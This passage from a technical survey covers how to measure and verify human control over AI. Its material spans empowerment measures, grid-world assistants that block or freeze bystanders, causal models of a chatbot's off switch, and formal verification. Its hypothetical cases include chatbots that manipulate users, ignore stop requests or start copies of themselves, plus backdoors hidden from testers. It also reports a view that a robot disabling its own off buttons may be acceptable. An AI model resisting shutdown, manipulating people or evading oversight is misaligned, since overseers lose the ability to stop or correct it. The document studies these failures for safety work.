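where the sum runs over all the goals the person might have. Someone who can choose among k goals and attain any of them for certain has log₂ k bits. Setting ζ above 1 rewards reliability. With ζ = 2, the value used in the paper's experiment, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, each of which may lead to either of two further outcomes, is worth log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0.

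The AI does not need to know which goal a person has, but it needs a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal, including their habits and mistakes. The table compares the three measures for the chatbot, with ζ = 2 and two possible goals, "on" and "off". We assume that users ask plainly for what they want, that their goal is independent of L, and that we assess their power before anyone knows L or the result of the coin flip.

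| How the chatbot responds | Δ | Capacity in bits | Goal-based power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Misses one shutdown request in ten | 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Inverts every request | −1 | 1 | −∞ |
| Always shuts down, or never does | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows L | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Obeys or inverts on an unseen coin toss | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Unlike capacity, goal-based power distinguishes the obedient chatbot from the inverting one. But it also ranks a chatbot that always shuts down above one that follows L, even though users control neither. The chatbot that always shuts down scores higher because it reliably satisfies anyone who wants it off, and setting ζ = 2 gives extra weight to that reliability.

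The measure can also detect manipulation if the model of human behaviour includes it. Suppose manipulated users ask the chatbot to carry on when they want it off, and to turn off when they want it to carry on. If the chatbot obeys, they never get what they want, and their power is −∞. Under manipulate-invert, the chatbot does the opposite of what they ask, so the two reversals cancel and their power is one bit. Goal-based power can therefore be high even when an AI disregards what people say, because it measures whether they get what they want.

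Heitzig and Potham (2026) rebuild the measure from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They replace V with C, a discounted probability that the person attains the goal. C equals 1 once the person has attained the goal. Before then, it equals its expected value at the next step multiplied by a factor γ below 1. The axioms for combining goals require, among other things, that adding an unreachable goal change nothing and that power add up across two unconnected situations. Together, the axioms again yield the logarithm of a sum of powers, with ζ greater than 1.

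One of the axioms, neutrality, requires the measure to count only how attainable goals are, regardless of which goals they are. Colour themes therefore again count for more than the off switch. If the possible goals are "off" and "on" in each of eight colours, a user who can only choose the colour has 3 bits, while a user who can only switch the chatbot on or off has 1. The designer has to prevent this through the list of goals, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI maximising this kind of power could game the choice of list.

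### Helping one person at another's expense

Each of these measures describes one person, and an AI that raises one person's score may lower someone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies this with simulated people in small grid worlds. An assistant tries to empower a user while a bystander moves around the same grid. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some grids they must touch a key first. They can stand on the goal square together, so they have no reason to compete. The assistant does not know their goals.

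To measure lost influence, Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant. If J(π) is the bystander's expected empowerment when the assistant follows policy π, the loss is

D = J(π_ref) − J(π)

and the assistant disempowers the bystander if D is positive. They trained assistants on four objectives: an estimate of the user's empowerment, the variance of the user's final positions, the number of positions the user can reach, and the entropy of those positions. All four cut the bystander's empowerment in each of four hand-designed grids.

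| What the assistant can do | Result for the bystander |
|---|---|
| Walk around, pushing and pulling boxes | A box blocks the hallway the bystander needs |
| Walk around, only pushing boxes | A similar loss, although the user gains less |
| Move any box without being in the grid | A clear loss of influence |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant learns to freeze the bystander more and more often |

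In the first grid, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside without touching the box. Its objective did not refer to the bystander, so it did not favor this option.

Yang and colleagues made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the key and the goal. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The other four had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box. The assistant also disempowered the bystander when the two people had different goals.

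All 110 versions share the same walls and boxes, and the user starts trapped in a corner, so this 96% is not an estimate of how often the problem would arise elsewhere. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that disempowerment requires a bottleneck. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint that found it in 27–56% of procedurally generated environments.

To estimate a person's empowerment, the algorithm tries each possible first action, then moves everyone at random, including the assistant, and computes the mutual information between the first action and the person's final position. This estimate accounts for a hallway that the assistant has already blocked, but not for how the trained assistant would respond to the bystander's next move. An assistant that left the hallway open and stepped into it whenever the bystander approached could look harmless by this measure, much like the chatbot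 that opens windows to compensate for what its user does. The bystander's reward is a useful second check because it depends on what the trained assistant does, and it fell as well.

Restricting the assistant to pushing boxes didn't solve the problem, because it reduced the help more than the harm. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 problem layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward was significantly lower than with the assistant that served only the user. This method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which would be hard in a crowded hospital.

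### Adding up power across people

In a plain sum, one person's gain of a bit makes up for another's loss of a bit, even if it was the other's last. Heitzig and Potham give more weight to people with little power. In the 2026 paper, present power across everyone is

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h)

where I_h is the power of person h, and a larger ξ means more aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 and P is 0. If one of them drops to zero bits, that person alone contributes 1 to the sum, so P is below 0 however powerful the other becomes.

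The protection weakens as the group grows. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking away one person's last bit while raising the other two to 3 bits reduces it to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, which counts as an improvement. In general, no gain to k other people who start at 1 bit can outweigh the loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. To ensure that gains to a million others can't outweigh one person's loss, ξ has to be about 20. Similar formulas combine power over time and across uncertain futures, with penalties for unevenness and risk. The AI maximises the result "softly", choosing better actions more often rather than always choosing the best one, in case the measure omits something important.

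The 2025 paper tested the approach in one small grid world. A locked door stood between a person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot did not know the person's goal and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. This is encouraging, but the grid had only one person in it, so the experiment did not test how the formula divides power among people.

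The other evidence about behaviour comes from mathematical analysis of toy cases. An assistant that maximises capacity offers as many options as possible, but one that maximises goal-based power stops adding options when people start to make too many mistakes. If β measures how reliably a person picks the best option, the ideal menu has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, or roughly six when β = 2 and ζ = 2. The assistant also asks people to confirm their orders. If people give or confirm the wrong order 10% of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the formula in the 2026 paper implies that one confirmation raises a person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96, while a second lowers it slightly.

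For most parameter values, a robot that can disable its own off switches leaves its pause button working but disables the button that would destroy it, because destruction would permanently remove help that gives people more power. If its help is valuable enough, it may disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham think it is unclear whether this is undesirable, since the robot disables a button only when doing so increases human power by their measure. Judged by obedience, disabling the buttons is a clear failure. An AI that behaves this way also has more reason to resist shutdown the more people depend on it.

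### What a person adds to a better machine

Sometimes a person makes the final decision but relies on advice from a machine that is better at the task. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to quantify human responsibility in such cases. It divides the work into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and tracks the flow of information between person and machine through each. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) distinguish the responsibility people have according to a model, the responsibility they show in practice, and the responsibility they feel they have.

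A simple measure of how much human decisions matter is the share of uncertainty about the final decision that remains once we know the machine's advice. Suppose a monitoring program advises users on whether a conversation is doing them good, and it is right 95% of the time. A user's own impression is right 70% of the time, and the user's errors are independent of the program's. Half of all conversations are good for the user.

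| How the user decides | Correct decisions | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the monitor | 95% | 0 |
| Follows their own impression in half of all disagreements | 82.5% | 0.63 |
| Always follows their own impression | 70% | 0.90 |

When the user and the monitor disagree, the monitor is right 89% of the time, so the user does best by always following it, but then contributes nothing. Users can increase their share only by making more mistakes. If we swap the accuracies, so that the user is right 95% of the time and the monitor 70%, a user who ignores the monitor still has a share of 0.90 but now makes the right decision 95% of the time. A high share can therefore reflect either good judgment or misplaced confidence.

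Capacity is one bit in every row, because the user can overrule the monitor in any conversation and an obedient chatbot will comply. A rule that requires a human to approve each decision guarantees this capacity but does not ensure that the human adds anything. The capacity is still worth having if the monitor breaks down or its makers start to favour longer conversations, but only when users can tell that the monitor's advice has become worse than their own impression.

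## How the verdict depends on the model, and what a verifier can certify

Every test and measure so far takes the causal model as given. But two models can match on everything an auditor observes and still differ on whether a person has control. The respect-obey and L-reading chatbots had identical logs, but they differed only in their policies and shared the same environment. If the auditor is also unsure about the environment, even watching the AI try every possible policy may not reveal whether the person has control.

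### Two pairs of diagrams

Everitt and colleagues show this with two pairs of influence diagrams. The two diagrams in each pair imply the same joint distribution under every policy, but only one represents the causal relationships correctly. Their examples are abstract, so the chatbot functions below are illustrations.

In the first pair, one diagram lacks an arrow. Consider only users who would be better off without the chatbot. They have L = 0, so H = M, and they ask it to carry on only if it manipulates them. Let T be the length of the conversation in hours, which the chatbot wants to maximise. Suppose that in reality

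T = 1 + 2H − M

A conversation lasts one hour by default, a request to carry on adds two hours, and manipulation annoys people enough to cost one. A rival model has no arrow from H to T:

T = 1 + M

Since H always equals M, both models predict one hour without manipulation and two hours with it, however often the chatbot manipulates people. Their predictions differ only if something other than the chatbot sets H.

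| | T = 1 + 2H − M | T = 1 + M |
|---|---|---|
| T without manipulation | 1 | 1 |
| T with manipulation | 2 | 2 |
| T with manipulation and do(H = 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Highest T if the chatbot could also set H directly | 3 | 2 |
| The request controls T | Yes | No |
| Value of control for H | Yes | No |
| Instrumental control incentive on H | Yes | No |

The models in the second pair differ in the direction of the arrow between H and X. Suppose an app stores a setting X (0 = stop, 1 = carry on), and the chatbot reads X before choosing whether to run or stop (O). The chatbot scores 1 for running when X = 1, −1 for running when X = 0, and 0 for stopping. In reality, half of users choose H = 0 and half choose H = 1, and the app copies their choice, so X = H. In the rival model, the app sets X at random and users accept the preselected value, so H = X.

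The two variables match in either case, and each value occurs half the time, so no policy for O can reveal which came first. The best policy is O = X in both models, with an expected score of ½. If the user's choice comes first, it determines what the chatbot does, and H has a response incentive. Setting H to 1 would also raise the chatbot's score to 1. If the app's choice comes first, the user's choice has no effect on anything.

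Both rival diagrams satisfy the older standard of Heckerman and Shachter, which requires arrows to be causal only downstream of a decision, so Everitt and colleagues require more. They point out that designers often know the causal relationships because they built the system. For example, a designer could tell from the app's code whether it copies the user's choice or fills in a default. The designer could learn much less from the code about how a conversation affects a user's judgment.

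Testers who can set the request themselves can tell the models apart in both pairs, but they still cannot verify some claims about control, as with the coin policy. Carey describes two models of a sprinkler and a lawn that are meant to agree on every intervention and differ on counterfactuals. The printed probabilities do not quite achieve this, because the second model needs 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 in place of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05. With the corrected numbers, the same pair can describe two chatbots. One obeys in 90% of background settings and does the opposite in the other 10%. The other obeys in 80%, always stops in 10% and always runs in 10%. Testers who send requests at random will find that both obey 90% of the time, but the user controls shutdown in every setting with the first chatbot and in only 80% with the second.

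Carey uses the term "cross-world query" for a comparison of one conversation under two different requests, and reports the criticism that such queries depend on assumptions no experiment could test. Experiments can still give a lower limit on how often the chatbot would follow both requests. If it stops with probability a under do(H = 0) and runs with probability b under do(H = 1), it must follow both in at least a + b − 1 of settings, which here is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. Obedience avoids the problem because its condition, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, involves only one request.

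### Choosing the variables

The most dangerous thing to leave out of a model is a way for the AI to affect the outcome. For the obedient chatbot that starts a copy of itself, S = max(O, K). A modeller who never thought of copies would write S = O and could prove that the user controls shutdown in every setting. The proof would be valid for that model but wouldn't apply to the actual chatbot. A more careful modeller could let K stand for anything else the chatbot may have set running, and allow it to take either value. The proof of obedience then fails until somebody shows that K stays at 0, perhaps because the chatbot has no permission to start programs. This makes engineers defend an assumption that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

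The list of possible human choices also affects the verdict. The basic test needs only two choices that lead to different outcomes, so adding a choice can change the verdict from no control to control, but never the reverse. If a modeller lists "cut the power to the data centre" among the options of somebody at home with a phone, a chatbot that ignores every message will pass. The list should therefore contain only what that person can do and knows how to do.

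The modeller must also decide when in the person's thinking the decision happens. Let J be the conclusion a user reaches after thinking it over, and C the button the user then clicks, where 0 means "stop" for both. A chatbot can interfere before the user reaches a conclusion, such as by giving false information, or afterwards, such as by showing repeated screens that ask whether they are sure. The table assumes that these tactics always work.

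| What the chatbot does | S depends on L (values) | S depends on J (conclusion) | S depends on C (click) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the user alone and obeys the click | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misleads the user, then obeys the click | No | Yes | Yes |
| Wears the user down after they have decided, then obeys the click | No | No | Yes |
| Reads the user's values and ignores the click | Yes | No | No |

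The first three chatbots pass if the human decision is the click, but only the first two pass if it is the conclusion. Requiring S to depend on all three variables leaves only the first chatbot, but that requirement is hard to test. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to use a variable only if it is clear how to measure it and intervene on it. Testers can easily send a click. It is much less clear how they would change somebody's conclusion without changing the reasons for it, and those reasons may affect other things too.

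The arrows in a causal diagram are also fixed, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such diagrams struggle to represent connections that change. Suppose the chatbot can move to a server that the off switch does not reach. The modeller can add a variable for whether the switch is connected, and let S equal H when it is and 1 when it isn't. The arrow from H to S then remains, but its effect varies. This works only for changes that the modeller foresaw.

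In some systems, changing one function causes another to change. Kenton and colleagues return to the redesigned recommender system, which earns reward for predicted clicks. If the developers had trained the click predictor on past user data, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions, and with them the reward and the best policy. The system would be adapting to how its posts influence people, which the redesign was supposed to prevent. A predictor built in some other way might not have this problem, yet the same influence diagram describes both systems. Kenton and colleagues conclude that we can trust incentives read from a diagram only if no function for an ordinary variable or a utility responds to changes in other functions.

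### When a coarse model is good enough

Any usable model merges details. In the chatbot model, S = 0 covers every hardware state in which the chatbot is off. Research on causal abstraction examines when such merging is harmless. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), a function τ translates each state of a detailed model into a state of a coarse one. Intervening in the detailed model and translating the result must then give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

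Suppose users can ask for shutdown by pressing a button or by typing "stop", and the chatbot responds only to the button. A modeller combines both requests into one variable, H, which equals 0 if the user does either.

| What the user does | H | S |
|---|---|---|
| Presses the button | 0 | 0 |
| Types "stop" | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

The coarse model has no correct answer for do(H = 0), because the result depends on how the user makes the request. The modeller has merged two variables with different effects. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) calls setting just one of several merged variables a partial intervention, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives cases where such an intervention has no counterpart in the coarse model.

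We could repair the model by keeping the two variables separate or by restricting which interventions it has to get right. *Abstracting Causal Models* takes the second approach in an example that merges an object's velocity, height and mass into its energy. The abstraction works once we disallow interventions on mass alone. For the chatbot, we could consider only requests made with the button. The coarse model would then be correct, but a proof based on it would not cover a user who types "stop".

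Definitions of abstraction also differ in what the two routes have to agree on. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (2022) requires agreement in every background setting, while *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) compares probability distributions. The weaker requirement is enough for obedience, which is a claim about probabilities, but not for the setting-by-setting test. For example, the two chatbots that obey nine times in ten have the same distributions after every request, so one could stand in for the other by this standard, even though the user has control in 100% of settings with one and 80% with the other.

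*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) raises a more basic worry by constructing an abstraction that meets a strict form of the definition but turns a model that is valid for interventions into one that is not. It proposes judging whether a model is valid for interventions on the chosen variables without first comparing it to a more detailed model. For an off switch, this would mean defining what counts as a request and as shutdown, then checking whether real requests have the effects the coarse model predicts.

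### Finding the decisions by experiment

The modeller also has to determine which variables are decisions, and Kenton and colleagues show how experiments can help. Their method pairs each variable with a second one that represents its rule, then tests which rules change when other rules do.

In one example, a mouse starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. A quarter of the time, it slips on ice and ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It will also go left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice is so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite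 side.

Two more experiments reveal what the mouse is doing:

- If its choice no longer affects where it ends up, it stops adapting to where the cheese is. It had been adapting because of the consequences of its choice, so the choice is a decision.
- If its position no longer affects whether it finds the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. Position therefore mattered to it only as a means, while finding the cheese is its utility.

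The same approach could show whether a user's request is a decision. Testers could tell users that the "stop" and "carry on" buttons have swapped functions. Users who are choosing will switch buttons, but someone who dismisses every dialog box by reflex will not. With an obedient chatbot, that person's click still determines whether the conversation ends, so they pass the basic test for control even though the click has nothing to do with what they want.

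The method is limited because its results depend on which variables the model includes. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, and the blueprint counts as a decision. If a modeller leaves the blueprint out, the thermometer itself counts as a decision made to get accurate readings. Similarly, if a modeller left users' requests out of the chatbot model, the chatbot's responses could look like its own decisions, made to serve what users want.

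The guarantee that the method finds the right diagram also assumes that every agent acts optimally after every change, and that no two agents share a utility function. When a robot and a human do share one, as in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the method attributes all their decisions to a single agent, so it fails to separate people's decisions from the AI's when the AI has the goals its designers intended.

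A more detailed diagram can be less reliable than a simpler one. Some reinforcement learning systems consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward each action will bring. A diagram that shows only the critic as an agent wrongly implies that the system has no incentive to influence its environment or its reward. The actor uses the critic's estimates to decide how to act on the environment. Kenton and colleagues get the right answer from a simpler diagram that omits the critic and its estimates and treats the system as one agent.

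### Control as a safety specification

Once the modeller has chosen a model, a condition such as obedience can become part of a formal proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a complete proof, an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computation increases.

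Without a world model, a verifier can check only how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs. For the chatbot that starts a copy of itself, it could confirm that O = H, which is a relation between input and output, but not whether anything is still running afterwards, which is a fact about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow specifications that contain "causal counterfactual queries", which ordinary reward functions usually cannot express, so both obedience and the basic test of control qualify as specifications.

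"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. A trained simulator that nobody can inspect is near the bottom. The ranking then rises through causal models learned by a machine, causal models fully audited by human experts, and models that are provably sound abstractions of the laws of physics. A simulator can run the same conversation twice with different requests and the same random numbers. But this comparison is informative only if the random numbers play the same role in the simulator as background factors do in reality. For example, suppose a chatbot obeys a request or does the opposite depending on a fair coin flip. A simulator that ignores the request and follows the coin could reproduce every statistic of the chatbot's behavior, but the comparison would wrongly show that requests have no effect.

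People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check every one. This works well for obedience, because the intervention do(H = 0) replaces whatever process produces the request, so the proof doesn't require predicting when people will ask for shutdown. Vigilance, however, concerns how people actually decide. If the set of behaviours includes a user who never asks for shutdown, an AI that would harm that user cannot pass. If the modeller excludes such users, the proof depends on their not existing, and evidence for that has to come from studying people.

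Similarly, a sound abstract model may allow outcomes that could never occur, but it must include every outcome that could. If such a model shows that the chatbot is always off after a request to stop, then the real chatbot also obeys that request. To prove that the request makes a difference in every setting, the verifier needs two requests whose sets of possible outcomes do not overlap. If the chatbot may also shut itself down because of a fault, "off" is possible after either request, and the verifier can use the model to certify obedience but not control in both directions.

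### Running the check

Before running anything, the verifier can look for a directed path from H to the outcome, since without one the person has no control. This search is fast even for large graphs. It is more useful after deleting any arrow into the AI's decision from an observation that its policy ignores. If a path remains, the verifier has to examine the functions:

1. Fix the AI's policy, so that every variable has a function.
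2. Choose a background setting.
3. Set H to each of its possible values in turn, and compute the outcome each time.
4. Check whether the outcomes satisfy the specification. For the basic test, at least two must differ. For obedience, the result for H = 0 must be shutdown.
5. Repeat for the other background settings, and add up the probabilities of those that fail.

For respect-obey, this takes two runs, because users' values affect shutdown only through the request, and setting the request removes that influence. L-reading needs four runs, one for each combination of L and H. The number of runs grows quickly as more background factors can affect the outcome by other routes. With 40 yes-or-no factors and two possible requests, a full check takes about 2.2 trillion runs, or 25 days at a million runs per second. With 50 factors, it takes about 71 years at the same speed.

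A mathematical proof can cover all the settings at once, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that these proofs are often hard even for relatively simple programs. They hope that AI will make automated theorem proving much easier. Good design can also leave less to prove. If the off switch cuts the power to the chatbot, the verifier does not need to analyse the neural network, provided the chatbot cannot disable the switch or keep running some other way. If the switch only sends a message that the chatbot could ignore, the proof depends on the policy, and the developers have to repeat it every time they retrain the chatbot.

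An easier alternative is to sample background settings at random. If N independent runs contain no failure, we can be 95% confident that the probability of failure is below about 3/N, so 3,000 runs without a failure give a bound of about one in a thousand. More samples can lower this bound, but they cannot establish that the probability of obedience is 1.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. If a failure could lose a billion points, three million clean runs would still not rule out an expected loss of 1,000 points. Random sampling is also a poor way to find deliberate traps. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone can hide a backdoor in a model so that it is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. A chatbot that disobeys only when a message contains a secret 40-bit code would fail on about one in a trillion random codes.

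Sampling within a world model lets a verifier compare two requests in the same background setting. Tests on a real chatbot don't allow this comparison, so they give only bounds on the amount of control, such as the 80% found earlier.

### Checking more than one model

Nobody can be certain that a world model is right, so Dalrymple and colleagues allow for a set of models or a probability distribution over them. With a set, the safest rule is that the specification must hold in every model. If the set included both models of conversation time, the verifier could not certify that users' requests control conversation time, because the requests have no effect on it in one of the models. Testers would have to rule out that model by setting the requests themselves.

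With a probability distribution over models, the verifier can report the probability that the specification holds. But ordinary data will not improve this figure if the rival models predict the same observations. By Bayes' rule, evidence shifts the odds between two models only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If we begin with 60% confidence in the model where requests work, a million logged conversations leave us at 60%. One conversation in which testers override the request would show which model is right, because these models are deterministic given M and H. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss AI methods that infer distributions over causal models from data. For questions about control, those data need to include experiments on human decisions.

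Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to use. The conversation-time models are an extreme case, since the wrong one predicts every log perfectly. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models that can be formally analyzed, and cites methods for measuring the error from simplifying the world. To support a claim about control, these methods would have to measure the error when people make unusual requests, because measuring it only on typical conversations could leave out the ones that matter.

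Dalrymple and colleagues also show how errors in the world model weaken a guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a proof about 1,000 steps guarantees the property with a probability of only about 37%. Raising that to 90% requires an error rate of about one in ten thousand. The error rate must also hold in the situations the AI brings about. A model may be accurate on average and still be wrong about the unusual states that a capable system seeks out because they serve its objective.

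Critics may object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the proof can account for uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would be evidence that accurate models are possible. But this last argument only suggests that an accurate model can exist inside a powerful AI, whereas verification requires one that people can understand and check.

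### Specifying what the AI may do

A specification can also leave human decisions out and list what the AI is allowed to do. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, define loss of control for AI agents in this way. An agent loses control if, at some moment, three things are true:

- It takes an action that the operator has not authorised in the current situation.
- The action changes something that an outside observer could detect.
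- No safeguard interrupts the change.

Thinking about a forbidden action does not count, and neither does an attempt that the system blocks. The definition needs no counterfactuals because it concerns only what the agent did, what it was allowed to do and what changed as a result. Either approach can therefore give a positive verdict where the other gives a negative one. In the table, the operator lets the chatbot run until someone asks it to stop.

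| What happens | Loss of control under Ying and colleagues' definition | Basic test of the user's control over shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot would ignore a request to stop, but nobody makes one | No | Fails |
| It manipulates users with permitted messages, then obeys them | No | Passes |
| It obeys every request to stop, but deletes a user's files without permission | Yes | Passes |
| It ignores a request to stop and carries on talking | Yes | Fails |

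The first and last rows describe the same policy. The chatbot counts as a case of lost control only when somebody asks it to stop, although its users never had control. If a request to stop withdraws the chatbot's permission to continue, avoiding loss of control in this sense requires obedience on distribution, meaning that the chatbot stops whenever people actually ask. An operator can monitor this as conversations happen, without a world model. But the operator needs a causal model or an experiment to find out how the chatbot would respond to a request nobody has made yet.
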